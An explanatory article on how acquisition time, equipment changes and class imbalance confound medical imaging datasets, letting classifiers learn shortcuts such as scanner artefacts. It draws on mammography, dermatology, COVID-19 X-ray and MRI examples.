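# Confounding by acquisition time and class imbalance in medical imaging datasets

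## How medical imaging datasets are built and tested

Confounding by acquisition time occurs when the images of one diagnosis in a medical imaging dataset come largely from different years than the images of another. Machines, settings and procedures change over the years in ways that affect the images, so a computer model trained on such data can learn to distinguish images by when they were taken instead of by diagnosis. It then scores well on held-back images from the same dataset but can fail on new patients. *Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging* (2026) reports that in one set of thermal breast images, the year of acquisition alone separated sick patients from normal ones about as well as the image models did.

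### Images, metadata and labels

Hospitals store their scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), from which radiologists open them. The files follow the DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) standard, and each one contains the pixels and a header of named fields, the metadata. The metadata typically give the date of the exam, the make and model of the machine, its software version, the body part and the type of exam. They also include technical settings, such as the pixel spacing of the detector and the peak voltage of the X-ray tube (Kooi, 2022, *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*).

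*Successes and challenges in extracting information from DICOM image databases* lists case selection, retrieval, removal of identifying details, cleaning, curation and storage as steps in turning an archive into a dataset. *The EMory BrEast imaging Dataset (EMBED)* (Jeong, Vey and colleagues, 2022) describes a large example, a collection of mammograms (breast X-rays) from Emory University in Atlanta. The team selected adult women who had a mammogram at any of four hospitals between 2013 and 2020, which gave 364,896 exams from about 116,000 patients. Their software pulled the DICOM files out of PACS, converted the pixels to ordinary image files and saved the header fields separately. To protect privacy, the team also shifted every date by an amount fixed for each patient. This preserves the time between a patient's exams but removes the true calendar dates, which makes it harder to tell which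 years the cancers came from.

About three quarters of the EMBED exams are screening exams, which look for disease in women without symptoms. The rest are diagnostic exams, which follow up a symptom or a suspicious finding and often include magnified or specially compressed views. Jeong and colleagues found a header field that distinguished these views from standard ones without error in 5,000 test images, but they warn that the field may have that meaning only at Emory.

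Imaging metadata can be wrong or inconsistent. *The Trials and Tribulations of Assembling Large Medical Imaging Datasets* (Magudia, Bridge and colleagues, 2021) describes an effort to retrieve 23,186 abdominal CT exams from 2012 from one group of hospitals. Of these, 283 were mislabeled exams of other kinds, such as biopsies or bone scans. The identifiers of 10,089 exams needed reformatting, partly because one hospital had changed its record system. The recorded exam date was sometimes the day of the scan, sometimes the day the images reached the archive and sometimes the day a radiologist signed the report. After three months and at least 300 hours of work, the team had 22,852 usable exams. An error of a few days hardly matters when the question is about years. The rules for linking images to records had also changed over time, which is a bigger problem because a search that works for one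 year can miss exams from another.

The diagnosis label usually comes from outside the image file. In mammography, radiologists rate each exam on the BI-RADS scale. *MammoClean* (Zafari, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes category 1 as no abnormality, 2 as a benign finding, 4 as a suspicious finding, 5 as a chance of cancer above 95%, and 6 as cancer already confirmed by biopsy. Category 4 covers a 2% to 95% chance of malignancy, so a dataset that labels every category 4 exam as cancer will include women who do not have the disease. Some datasets have no more reliable label. *Label leakage through file headers* (Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi, 2026) examined a copy of a mammography dataset from King Abdulaziz University that had BI-RADS categories but no biopsy results.

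Biopsy is the stronger evidence, but doctors do not biopsy women whose mammograms look normal, so the labels for these women have to come from follow-up. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026), which uses the public part of EMBED, bases its cancer labels on biopsy results within 180 days of the exam and normal labels on negative screening within 500 days of follow-up. This gave 91,809 images from 8,126 patients, 681 of them with cancer. The researchers then randomly discarded normal images until about 30% of the remaining images showed cancer. Steps like this are common, so the mix of diagnoses in a dataset often reflects its builders' decisions more than the mix in the clinic.

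The *acquisition conditions* of an image are the machine, software, settings, calibration and handling that shape it. Few datasets record all of these, so researchers often have to use the date instead. An *acquisition period* is a span of time in which a hospital made its images, used as a proxy for its equipment, settings and procedures at the time. The *collection window* of a diagnosis is the range of dates from which its images come. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask researchers to report the acquisition protocol, an item new in that edition, and to include dates in the inclusion criteria. Researchers can satisfy both items without reporting a separate collection window for each diagnosis.

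### Training and scoring a classifier

A classifier takes an image and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for the presence of a disease. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which have millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs a batch of labelled images through the network, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. The developers then test the model on images kept out of training, change the data or the design, and train again. Kooi describes this as a loop that continues until the result is good enough.

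The training procedure does not distinguish relevant features, such as a tumour, from irrelevant ones, such as the grain of a detector, so a model can learn any pattern that lowers its error. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) describes a skin cancer model that was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, because doctors had tended to include one when photographing worrying lesions.

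To turn a score into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold above which the result counts as positive. *Sensitivity* is then the share of diseased cases that come out positive, and *specificity* the share of healthy cases that come out negative:

sensitivity = P(positive | diseased)  
specificity = P(negative | healthy)

Suppose a model gives two cancers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal images the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.7, it detects one of the two cancers and flags no normal images, so sensitivity is 50% and specificity is 100%. With a threshold of 0.35, it detects both cancers but also flags one normal image, so sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 67%. A threshold that works at one hospital may not work at another. Kelly and colleagues cite a chest X-ray model whose specificity at a single fixed threshold ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets.

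The *AUC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the choice of threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(S<sub>diseased</sub> > S<sub>healthy</sub>) + ½ P(S<sub>diseased</sub> = S<sub>healthy</sub>)

The five images above form six pairs of one cancer and one normal image. The cancer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. An input that has no bearing on the disease should therefore give an AUC near 0.5. If the AUC is much higher, something other than disease is correlated with the label. For example, Toufah and colleagues predicted malignancy in part of a Chinese mammography collection from the serial number in the patient identifier alone, and reached an AUC of 0.99.

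All of these measures depend on which diseased and healthy cases a test set holds, not simply on how many of the cases are diseased. Kooi gives the example of a model that finds every diseased case in images from manufacturer A's machines and half of those from manufacturer B's. If 90% of the diseased test cases come from A and the rest from B, the reported sensitivity is 95%. At a hospital with the proportions reversed, the model's sensitivity would be 55%.

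### Ways of splitting the data

A network can memorise its training images, so its score on them is a poor measure of how well it will do on new ones. Researchers therefore divide a dataset into a *training set*, from which the model learns, a *tuning set*, for comparing versions of the model, and a *test set*, which they are supposed to leave unused until the end. Machine learning papers usually call the tuning set the "validation set". Tejani and colleagues discourage that term because medical readers may think it means the model has been shown to be valid.

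All images of one patient have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. A standard mammography exam yields two views of each breast, and a brain scan yields dozens of slices that look nearly alike. *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* tested what happens when this rule is broken. Every person in a brain MRI dataset was given a random label, so that there was nothing medical to learn, and three networks were trained on individual slices. When slices of the same person could fall on both sides of the split, the networks reached 95% accuracy on the test set. When each person stayed on one side, accuracy was 50%, which is chance level. Presumably the networks had matched test slices to training slices of the same brain and given them the same label. Retinal datasets carry the same risk because they can include both eyes of one patient, according to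 *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026). That paper also cites a review in which more than half of the surveyed MRI studies of Alzheimer's disease may have had some form of leakage between training and test data.

Splitting the data by patient is the minimum. It stops a model from scoring higher on the test by recognising patients it saw in training, but the model can still score higher by recognising the scanner or the year an image was taken. Whether the test exposes this depends on how the researchers choose the patients for the training and test sets.

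In a *random split*, researchers assign patients to the training and test sets by chance. Both sets then contain patients from the same hospitals, machines and years in about the same proportions. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to calling the two sets independent, because both come from one source. They also consider a random split wasteful for small datasets and prefer methods that reuse all the data, such as cross-validation. In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into, say, five groups and test on each group in turn, using a model trained on the other four. This makes the performance estimate steadier but doesn't help against confounding. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, point out that any link between diagnosis and acquisition conditions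 is spread evenly across the groups, so a model that relies on this link scores better on every test group.

In a *split by date*, researchers train a model on earlier patients and test it on later ones. Collins and colleagues advise against this during model development because a model trained on the older data may not fit current care, and one trained on the newer data would have to be tested on the older data. These are good objections if the aim is to build the best possible model from the available data. But a split by date can reveal reliance on the acquisition period that a random split cannot, provided that acquisition conditions changed at the cutoff date and both diagnoses occur on each side of it.

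The third option is to test the model at another hospital. Tejani and colleagues call this external testing, as opposed to internal testing on held-back data from the original source. It is the most direct check on *generalisation*, meaning how well a model performs on patients and images from outside the data it learned from. Performance can drop substantially. In experiments on X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and clinical notes, Ong Ly and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.87 on test data from the original source and 0.68 on data from elsewhere. Such a drop has several possible causes, since another hospital differs in its patients and labelling habits as well as its machines. A good result is also inconclusive if both hospitals have the same link between diagnosis and equipment.

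With data from many sites, researchers can leave out one site at a time and test the model on it. Collins and colleagues describe a model for predicting deterioration in covid-19 patients. Its developers did this with data from nearly 75,000 people in nine UK regions, and the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. Few imaging studies test their models this thoroughly. Kelly and colleagues cited a review in which 6% of 516 studies had tested their model on external data. That figure is from 2019, but *Radiomics in Medical Imaging*, a 2026 review of methods that compute numerical features from scans, still finds that researchers underuse both external tests and tests on later patients.

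### Three terms and an invented dataset

*Class imbalance* is a large difference in the number of examples per diagnosis, and the diagnosis with few examples is the *rare class*. Imbalance is normal in screening data. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports that 3.37% of samples are positive in EMBED and 2.12% in a mammography set from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

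In an imaging dataset, a *confounder* is a variable that is associated with both the diagnosis label and the appearance of the image but is not a sign of the disease. For example, the make of the scanner is a confounder if the hospital that sees most of the cancers buys its scanners from a different manufacturer than the other hospitals do.

A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on attributes of a dataset that are only spuriously correlated with the task, as described in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023). The rule works on that dataset but fails where the correlation is absent.

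Later sections reuse an invented dataset, because real ones rarely have clean numbers. It has 2,200 mammograms, each from a different woman. All 2,000 normal images date from 2021 and 2022. Cancers are scarce, so the 200 cancer images were collected over a longer period, at 20 a year from 2013 to 2022. As a result, 160 cancer images predate every normal image, and the other 40 date from 2021 and 2022.

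| Year of the mammogram | Normal | Cancer | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2013–2020 | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| 2021–2022 | 2,000 | 40 | 2,040 |
| All years | 2,000 | 200 | 2,200 |

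## Why rare diagnoses come from other years and machines

In the invented dataset, the cancer images took ten years to collect and the normal images took two. If its builders had used only images from 2021 and 2022, they would have had just 40 cancers to train on.

The rarer the disease, the wider this gap can get. Suppose a fraction *p* of exams show disease, and a team wants equal numbers of diseased and healthy cases and takes every case as it comes. The hospital sees (1 − *p*)/*p* healthy cases for each diseased one, so the collection windows differ by the same factor:

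window of diseased class / window of healthy class = (1 − *p*) / *p*

At *p* = 2% the ratio is 49, so a team can collect as many normal exams in one week as cancers in almost a year. It could still draw the same number of normal exams evenly from all the years that supplied the cancers. But recent exams tend to be easier to retrieve and link to patient records, and 2,000 normal images from two years can seem like enough if the team considers only the count.

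A long collection window does no harm if the imaging stays the same. A change of machine is also harmless if the proportion of cancers in the dataset is the same before and after it, because the machine then carries no information about the diagnosis. But if the hospital in the invented example had replaced its mammography machine at the end of 2020, every image from the old machine would show a cancer. A model that recognises the old machine could then detect 160 of the 200 cancers, a sensitivity of 80%, with no false alarms and without using any feature of the breast.

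### The Gdansk mammograms

A change smaller than a new machine can be enough. Bobowicz, Rygusik and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Based Deep Learning System for Classification of Breast Lesions*, trained a network to separate cancer from non-cancer on 1,968 mammograms of 789 patients. All the images came from one scanner model, a Siemens Mammomat Inspiration, at the University Clinical Centre in Gdansk, Poland, between 2012 and 2022. A biopsy or surgical specimen confirmed every cancer.

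| | Non-cancer | Cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients | 392 | 397 |
| Images of the left breast | 582 | 412 |
| Images of the right breast | 592 | 382 |
| All images | 1,174 | 794 |

The two classes have nearly equal numbers of patients, but 60% of the images are from the non-cancer class. The cancer class has exactly two images per patient, which suggests that each of these women contributed the two standard views of the affected breast, while many of the others contributed images of both breasts. A hospital sees far more women without breast cancer than with it, so a team that ends up with nearly equal numbers of patients must have selected the two groups differently.

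The network cuts each mammogram into square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, *h*. A small second network gives each patch an attention weight, *a*, and the weights of all the patches add up to 1. The classifier at the end receives only the weighted average:

B = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a<sub>K</sub>h<sub>K</sub>

A patch with a large weight contributes most to this average, so a map of the weights indicates which parts of the image the result depends on.

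The first training runs gave surprisingly high scores after only a few passes through the data. Techniques that normally keep a network from memorising its training images did not improve them. The team became suspicious, went through the results group by group and looked at the attention maps. The largest weights were at the edge of the image, near the chest wall, where some of the mammograms had a thin line of very bright pixels. The line came from a misaligned collimator, the part of the machine that confines the X-ray beam to the area being imaged. It has no clinical meaning, and the medical experts had not noticed it. But it was strongly associated with cancer in this dataset, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of cancer.

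It is a little unclear how strongly the line was associated with cancer. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, write that it occurred only in images from cancer patients. Bobowicz and colleagues, whose team included Grochowski, write that it occurred "mainly" in cancer cases. Either way, a network that detected the line could use it to predict cancer.

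To remove the line, the team shifted every image, including those without it, towards the chest wall by a fixed amount, so that a strip 20 pixels wide (1.7 mm at the scanner's full resolution) dropped off the edge. Cropping only the affected images would have created a new difference between the classes. The attention maps then moved to medically relevant parts of the breast.

In five-fold cross-validation, accuracy was 82.8% with the line and 76.4% without it, a difference of 6.4 percentage points that Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski give as approximately 7. The AUC fell only from 0.866 to 0.846, which is less than the variation between the five test groups, so someone who compared only AUCs could easily have dismissed the change as noise. The level of the scores would not have revealed the problem either. After further changes to the design, Bobowicz and colleagues' sound model reached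 81.6% accuracy and an AUC of 0.896 on the cleaned images, which is about as good as the flawed model's results.

Bobowicz and colleagues give a single range of years for the whole dataset. According to the survey, an inspection of the metadata confirmed that the rarer class covered a wider range of acquisition years. This suggests that the collimator may have been misaligned during a period from which the dataset has mostly cancers, and that a technician later corrected it. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski offer the link between acquisition years and collimator calibration only as a possibility. Testing it would require the dates of the affected images and the scanner's service records.

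The explanation is plausible, though. If it is right, checking the dataset for differences in equipment would have found nothing, because every image header lists the same manufacturer and model. The date would have been the only clue in the metadata.

### Archives assembled from parts

Teams that cannot find enough rare cases in their own records often add a second archive that is rich in them. The combined dataset can be confounded even if each archive is sound. Suppose one hospital contributes 2,000 routine exams with 40 cancers, and a referral centre contributes 400 exams with 200 cancers. A model that labels only the referral centre's exams as cancer finds 200 of the 240 cancers (83% sensitivity) and clears 1,960 of the 2,160 normal exams (91% specificity). Within either archive, it gives every exam the same label, so it cannot separate cancers from normal exams. A mammography study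 that pooled US exams with a cancer-rich UK collection had this problem.

The Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD), on which the Gdansk team also trained and tested its network, has a similar structure. Toufah and colleagues describe two branches, one with benign and malignant cases that have biopsy results and the other with cases of known molecular subtype. Only cancers are classified by such subtypes, so the second branch presumably contains no benign cases. The patient identifier's prefix, which indicates the branch, predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.78.

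This matters because images from the two branches probably look different. Toufah and colleagues also tried to predict malignancy from four simple measures of sharpness and contrast. On the pooled dataset, these measures exceeded an AUC of 0.60, the limit the team had set in advance for stopping a study. Within the first branch, their AUC was 0.58.

When Bobowicz and colleagues trained on CMMD without first training on the Gdansk images, they obtained AUCs of 0.77 and 0.79, about the same as the prefix alone gives. The similarity may be a coincidence and does not prove that their network recognised the branches. But cross-validation on the pooled data cannot rule out that it did, because every test group contains both branches.

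Restricting the data to one branch does not necessarily solve the problem. The AUC of 0.99 for patient serial numbers, mentioned earlier, comes from the first CMMD branch alone. Patients in that branch seem to have been numbered largely one diagnosis at a time. Their order may reflect how the files were compiled rather than when the images were acquired. Even so, if the compilers handled benign and malignant cases in separate batches, any difference in export or processing between the batches would correlate with the diagnosis.

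Toufah and colleagues used a copy of the Saudi mammography dataset from King Abdulaziz University that had 60 suspicious breasts and 938 normal ones. They found that no suspicious image had the same dimensions as any normal image, so width and height alone were enough to separate the classes perfectly.

### Labels that take years to confirm

Normal labels depend on follow-up, so they take longer to confirm than cancers. In Gdansk, a woman with a normal mammogram counted as non-cancer only if she had at least one further negative mammogram or ultrasound scan. Suppose women return for screening every two years and the archive closes in December 2022. A normal mammogram from 2022 has no later exam to confirm it, while a cancer from 2022 can be included immediately. The last years of the collection then contain only cancers.

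The invented dataset has the opposite pattern, with only cancers in its early years. A dataset can have both patterns if its builders go far back for cancers and also wait until normal cases are confirmed as normal. In the thermal breast images in *Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging*, the normal cases date from 2012 to 2014 and the sick ones from 2013 to 2020, so the later years contain only sick patients, whatever the reason.

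Follow-up can also determine which machine takes the images. *The HAM10000 dataset* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes 10,015 close-up photographs of pigmented skin lesions, collected over 20 years at a university clinic in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. They were the training set for an international classification challenge in 2018.

The oldest Vienna images are film slides from before the clinic had digital cameras. The team scanned these, cropped them by hand and adjusted their contrast and colour. From 2005 the clinic used a digital camera, the DermLite FOTO. Since 2015 it has also used the MoleMax HD system to monitor patients at high risk of melanoma. The Queensland images date from 2008 to 2017 and come from other DermLite models.

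| Diagnosis | Film slides, Vienna | DermLite FOTO, Vienna (from 2005) | MoleMax HD, Vienna (from 2015) | Queensland practice (2008–2017) | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Moles (nevi) | 350 | 1,832 | 3,720 | 803 | 6,705 |
| Melanoma | 67 | 680 | 24 | 342 | 1,113 |
| Benign keratoses | 10 | 475 | 124 | 490 | 1,099 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5 | 211 | 2 | 296 | 514 |
| Actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease | 0 | 32 | 0 | 295 | 327 |
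| Vascular lesions | 3 | 82 | 54 | 3 | 142 |
| Dermatofibroma | 4 | 51 | 30 | 30 | 115 |
| All images | 439 | 3,363 | 3,954 | 2,259 | 10,015 |
| Confirmed by pathology | 100% | 77.1% | 1.2% | 100% | 53.3% |

Moles make up 94% of the MoleMax images and melanomas 0.6%, compared with 54% and 20% of the DermLite images from the same department. The difference arises because the clinic's doctors photograph the moles of high-risk patients every 6 to 12 months, and Tschandl and colleagues accepted a mole as benign if it had not changed over three visits or a year and a half. They used this rule only for moles, since dermatologists don't usually monitor other benign lesions. The clinic also photographed some of the MoleMax melanomas with the DermLite camera, and those extra pictures went into the DermLite series.

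In mammography, confirmed normal images tend to be older because the clean follow-up that confirms them comes later. The waiting period has the opposite effect here. Tschandl and colleagues kept only the most recent photograph of each monitored mole, so these benign images come from the end of the follow-up and tend to be newer.

The table can also be used to estimate how well the source alone predicts melanoma. Among moles and melanomas, melanomas make up 30% of the Queensland images, 27% of those from the Vienna camera, 16% of the slides and 0.6% of the MoleMax images. A predictor that scores each image only by the percentage for its source separates melanomas from moles with an AUC of 0.78. A network could exploit this only to the extent that it can recognise the source from the cropped and corrected images.

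For some diagnoses, images from different sources differ in more than the year they were taken. The Queensland practice supplied 90% of the cases of actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease, which are precancerous or early cancerous conditions caused by sunlight. Its patients typically have severe chronic sun damage, so the skin around their lesions differs from that of the Vienna patients. The two sites also used different equipment. Matching the images by year would not remove either difference.

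### Sicker patients and other machines

Diagnosis and equipment can become linked within one hospital on a single day. For a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. A patient who cannot get out of bed is usually X-rayed from front to back, often with a mobile machine. In *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets*, Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues (2020) examined a collection of 1,311 patients from 11 hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Signs of COVID-19 were least common in the standing back-to-front images and most common in the front-to-back ones. A smaller Spanish dataset of 215 patients showed the same tendency.

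The type of view is a real clue to how ill a patient is, so using it can help a model make correct predictions at these hospitals. But the model is then relying on a decision that staff made before taking the image. If another hospital X-rays all its emergency patients in bed, the type of view won't help the model tell which of them are more ill.

Treatment can also cause confounding. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues cite an evaluation of a large US chest X-ray dataset, which found that 80% of the positive cases of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) already had a chest drain. Many of these images showed no other sign of the condition, so a model trained on them could learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

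Toufah and colleagues summarise a study of hip fractures in which the scanner model could be predicted from the X-ray with an AUC of 1.00. When the researchers tested their fracture model on cases balanced for patient characteristics and hospital procedures, its performance fell to chance. They balanced other variables along with the scanner, so the result does not measure the scanner's contribution separately.

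### COVID-19 X-rays as the limiting case

In all of these examples, a more careful team could have found both classes in the same period. With a new disease, however, there are no positive images from before it appeared. The COVID-19 X-rays in public datasets date from 2020 on, and many of the negative images that researchers combined with them came from older archives. The Valencia group, for instance, had positive patients from February to April 2020, while its general chest X-ray collection came from one hospital between 2009 and 2017. A dataset has *overlap* if every class appears in every acquisition period. A dataset built from these two sources has no overlap, so the effect of the disease on the image can't be separated from the effect of the period using the data alone.

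In the first months of the pandemic, few images of COVID-negative patients from 2020 were public. The best-known open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, which its makers gathered from websites and journal articles, had about 650 images when Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues reviewed it. About 450 showed COVID-19 and only 20 had no finding. Anyone who wanted to train a classifier on it had to get images of healthy lungs elsewhere.

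One popular COVID-19 compilation took its non-COVID images from a children's hospital in Guangzhou, China. Those children were one to five years old, while the youngest patient in the COVID-19 collection was 20, so a model could score perfectly by telling adults from children. Another compilation, COVIDx, took its normal and ordinary pneumonia cases from a US archive that predates the pandemic. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues call such composite datasets completely confounded. They also cite an experiment in which a network identified the source dataset more than 90% of the time using only the border of the image, which contains no lung.

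Garcia Santa Cruz, Husch and Hertel directly tested what complete confounding does in *The effect of dataset confounding on predictions of deep neural networks*. They used X-rays of children from Guangzhou and of adults from the US archive. Both sources include cases with and without pneumonia, so the researchers could create any link they wanted between source and pneumonia. They reduced the data to 1,584 images in each of four groups (healthy children, sick children, healthy adults and sick adults) and set aside 10% as a balanced test set. They then trained networks on mixtures ranging from balanced to completely confounded.

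When all the sick cases came from one age group and all the healthy ones from the other, the networks scored well on test images with the same link between age and diagnosis. On the balanced test set, they classified nearly every image correctly if its combination of age and diagnosis had occurred in training, but at most 4% of the images with other combinations. They had learned to recognise the source and ignored the pneumonia. Unfamiliar hospitals or scanners cannot explain the failure, because the balanced test images came from the same two archives as the training images.

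A little overlap did not prevent this. In a milder version, 95% of the sick cases came from one age group and 95% of the healthy ones from the other. The networks were still right less than 2% of the time for adults in the under-represented combinations, compared with 59% and 86% for children. Three network designs gave almost identical results. The researchers conjecture that more uniform datasets may be less prone to confounding. They treat age as the confounder for simplicity, although the archives also differ in scanners, protocols and processing.

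*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) is the best-known investigation of actual COVID-19 models. Testing a single model would have proved little, because the same training recipe can produce different models by chance. The researchers therefore built a model representative of those in dozens of studies, made small variations of it, and examined hundreds of models on thousands of X-rays, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Performance dropped on new datasets, by about half according to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where the team worked.

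These models date from the first year of the pandemic, and nobody would build a COVID-19 detector that way now, but the result is still useful as evidence about datasets. The models performed worse on outside data, which does not by itself prove that they used shortcuts, but DeGrave and colleagues also looked for shortcuts directly and concluded that the models had relied on them.

A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, suggests that how researchers assembled the data mattered more than the newness of the disease. It tested whether networks that respond to only one cue, such as image sharpness or contrast, could separate positive from negative cases. The sharpness and contrast networks could do this in COVIDx, but not in three other COVID-19 datasets, which medical professionals had curated. Those three may still contain shortcuts that these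 networks would miss, such as a link between diagnosis and the patient's position.

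## How an image reveals when and on what machine it was made

A classifier receives only pixels, so the date of an exam can mislead it only if images from different periods differ in some way that isn't due to disease. Let *x* be the image, *d* the diagnosis and *t* the acquisition period. If

P(x | d, t) = P(x | d)

then, among patients with the same diagnosis, the period makes no difference to the images and offers a model no shortcut.

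Real images rarely meet this condition. The bright line in the Gdansk mammograms was easy to see once someone looked for it, but most traces of the machine or the acquisition period are fainter.

### From the detector to the file

Digital sensors gain defective pixels as they age. *Temporal Image Forensics* (Jöchl and Uhl, 2025) reviews attempts to date ordinary photographs by these defects. Most are hot pixels, which produce a signal even in the dark. The defects appear suddenly and are permanent, and cosmic radiation probably causes most of them. They accumulate steadily, in one study at 0.035 a month per million pixels, so a 20-megapixel camera would gain about eight a year. An investigator with dated pictures from the same camera can use the defects in an undated one to place it in the sequence.

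Small pixels fail faster. An empirical formula gives the number of new defects per year and square millimetre of sensor as

D = A × S<sup>B</sup> × ISO<sup>C</sup>

where S is the pixel size in micrometres, ISO is the camera's sensitivity setting, and A, B and C are constants for the type of sensor. For one common type B is −3.03, so halving the pixel size multiplies the rate by about eight. Jöchl and Uhl checked the formula on eight cameras over about 17 months, and it fitted only partly. Two cameras showed no new defects at a high sensitivity setting, most likely because their software hid them. Medical X-ray detectors lose pixels too, and their software also fills the gaps from neighbouring pixels.

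Jöchl and Uhl re-examined a method that was supposed to date photographs by their sensor defects and found that it relied on something else, most likely the content of the scenes. In hospital archives, the mix of patients and exams also changes over the years, so a network that can predict the year of a scan has not necessarily found a trace of the machine.

Calibration can also leave a trace. X-ray detectors do not respond evenly across their surface, so the system corrects each image with maps derived from exposures to a uniform beam. *Evaluation of cassette‐based digital radiography detectors using standardized image quality metrics* describes how a detector can retain a faint ghost of a high-contrast image, which enters the correction maps in reverse if calibration follows too soon. Every image until the next calibration would then contain the ghost. A detector without this fault may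 still be recognisable. In preliminary work, *Identification of digital radiography image source*, Duan, Coatrieux and Shu (2014) found that X-ray systems leave a noise pattern similar to the one that identifies individual cameras.

Software then changes the image further. In CT, noise texture depends mainly on the method and filter that turn the raw measurements into slices, according to *Perceptual thresholds for differences in CT noise texture*. Some iterative methods reduce noise by making neighbouring points more alike. The resulting texture is coarser and can look plasticky or blotchy to radiologists. A hospital that switches to such a method changes the texture of its scans without buying a new scanner. Manufacturers also process images differently. Of the four makes of mammography machine in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*,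 Hologic's emphasises sharp features the most and Siemens's soft features the most.

Storage adds differences in file format, compression and image size. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) compared four public chest X-ray collections. Two came as PNG files, which keep every pixel value, and two as JPEG files, which discard some fine detail. They converted all the images to JPEG and resized them to the same dimensions because the collections would otherwise have been trivial to tell apart. Such a conversion makes the files uniform, but it can't restore detail lost to earlier compression or shrinking.

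Some marks are meant to be seen, such as the letters that mark the patient's left side on an X-ray. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* gives such text labels as an example of a shortcut. Habits of framing and positioning are harder to spot. One department's chest X-rays may include more of the neck or show the shoulders at a different angle than another's, though no single image looks wrong.

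### Gradual drift and abrupt change

Some of a machine's properties change gradually over time. An X-ray system's automatic exposure control ends the exposure when enough radiation has reached the detector, and the control's sensitivity largely determines how noisy the image is. The *ACPSEM position paper*, guidance from the medical physics college for Australia and New Zealand, recommends testing the control every two years and allows the exposure to deviate by up to 20% from its original value. A machine can therefore produce slightly noisier images each year and still pass the test.

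Replacing a scanner can suddenly change the measurements taken from its images. University Hospital Basel replaced a 1.5-tesla MRI scanner with a 3-tesla one in 2016. *Brain atrophy measurement over a MRI scanner change in multiple sclerosis* (Sinnecker, Schädelin et al., 2022) compared scans of 26 healthy people and 20 patients with multiple sclerosis from before and after the change, typically three and a half months apart. The healthy brains seemed to have lost 3.4% of their volume and the patients' brains 4.1%. Healthy people do not lose that much brain tissue in a few months, so nearly all of the apparent loss came from the change of scanner. If a dataset took its healthy scans from before the replacement and its patients' scans from after, the patients' brains would measure smaller even if the disease had no effect on brain volume.

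A smaller upgrade can have a smaller effect and still reverse a measured trend. *Brain MRI detects early-stage alterations and disease progression in Friedreich ataxia*, a study of an inherited nerve disease, switched scanner models from Trio to Prisma partway through. The measured volume of the cerebellum fell by an average of 0.7% a year when both scans came from the same model, but rose by 1.3% when the upgrade came between them. The researchers scanned five volunteers before and after the upgrade and found most measurements stable, but five people are too few to reveal such a small shift.

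A software upgrade can alter a machine's images enough to change an AI system's output. de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, found that an AI system for breast screening recalled about three times as many women after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment. The researchers needed a separate threshold for each software version.

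Drift makes the two classes easier to tell apart the more years separate their images. In the invented dataset, whose normal images all date from 2021 and 2022, the cancers from 2013 would be the easiest to recognise by their age and those from 2020 much harder. A sudden change distinguishes only images that fall on opposite sides of it, however many years separate them. If the hospital had replaced its machine at the end of 2016, the 80 cancers from 2013 to 2016 would be recognisable as images from the old machine, but the other 120 would not. A model that relied on the old machine alone would have a sensitivity of 40%, compared with 80% if the replacement had come at the end of 2020.

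### Melanoma slides from five institutes

Tissue slides can age after the biopsy. A laboratory cuts a thin section of tissue, stains it (usually with the dyes haematoxylin and eosin) and mounts it on glass. A scanner may digitise the slide years later. Scanning all the slides on one machine in one week would remove differences between scanners, but not differences in staining or storage.

Schmitt, Maron and colleagues (2021) tested how well networks could recognise such differences in *Hidden Variables in Deep Learning Digital Pathology*. They had 427 melanoma slides from five German institutes, each from a different patient. They trained separate networks to predict the year of preparation, the institute, the scanner and the patient's age. The networks classified each slide in small tiles, often thousands of them, and averaged the results. Performance was measured by balanced accuracy, the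 average of the percentages correct in each class. Guessing between two classes gives 50%.

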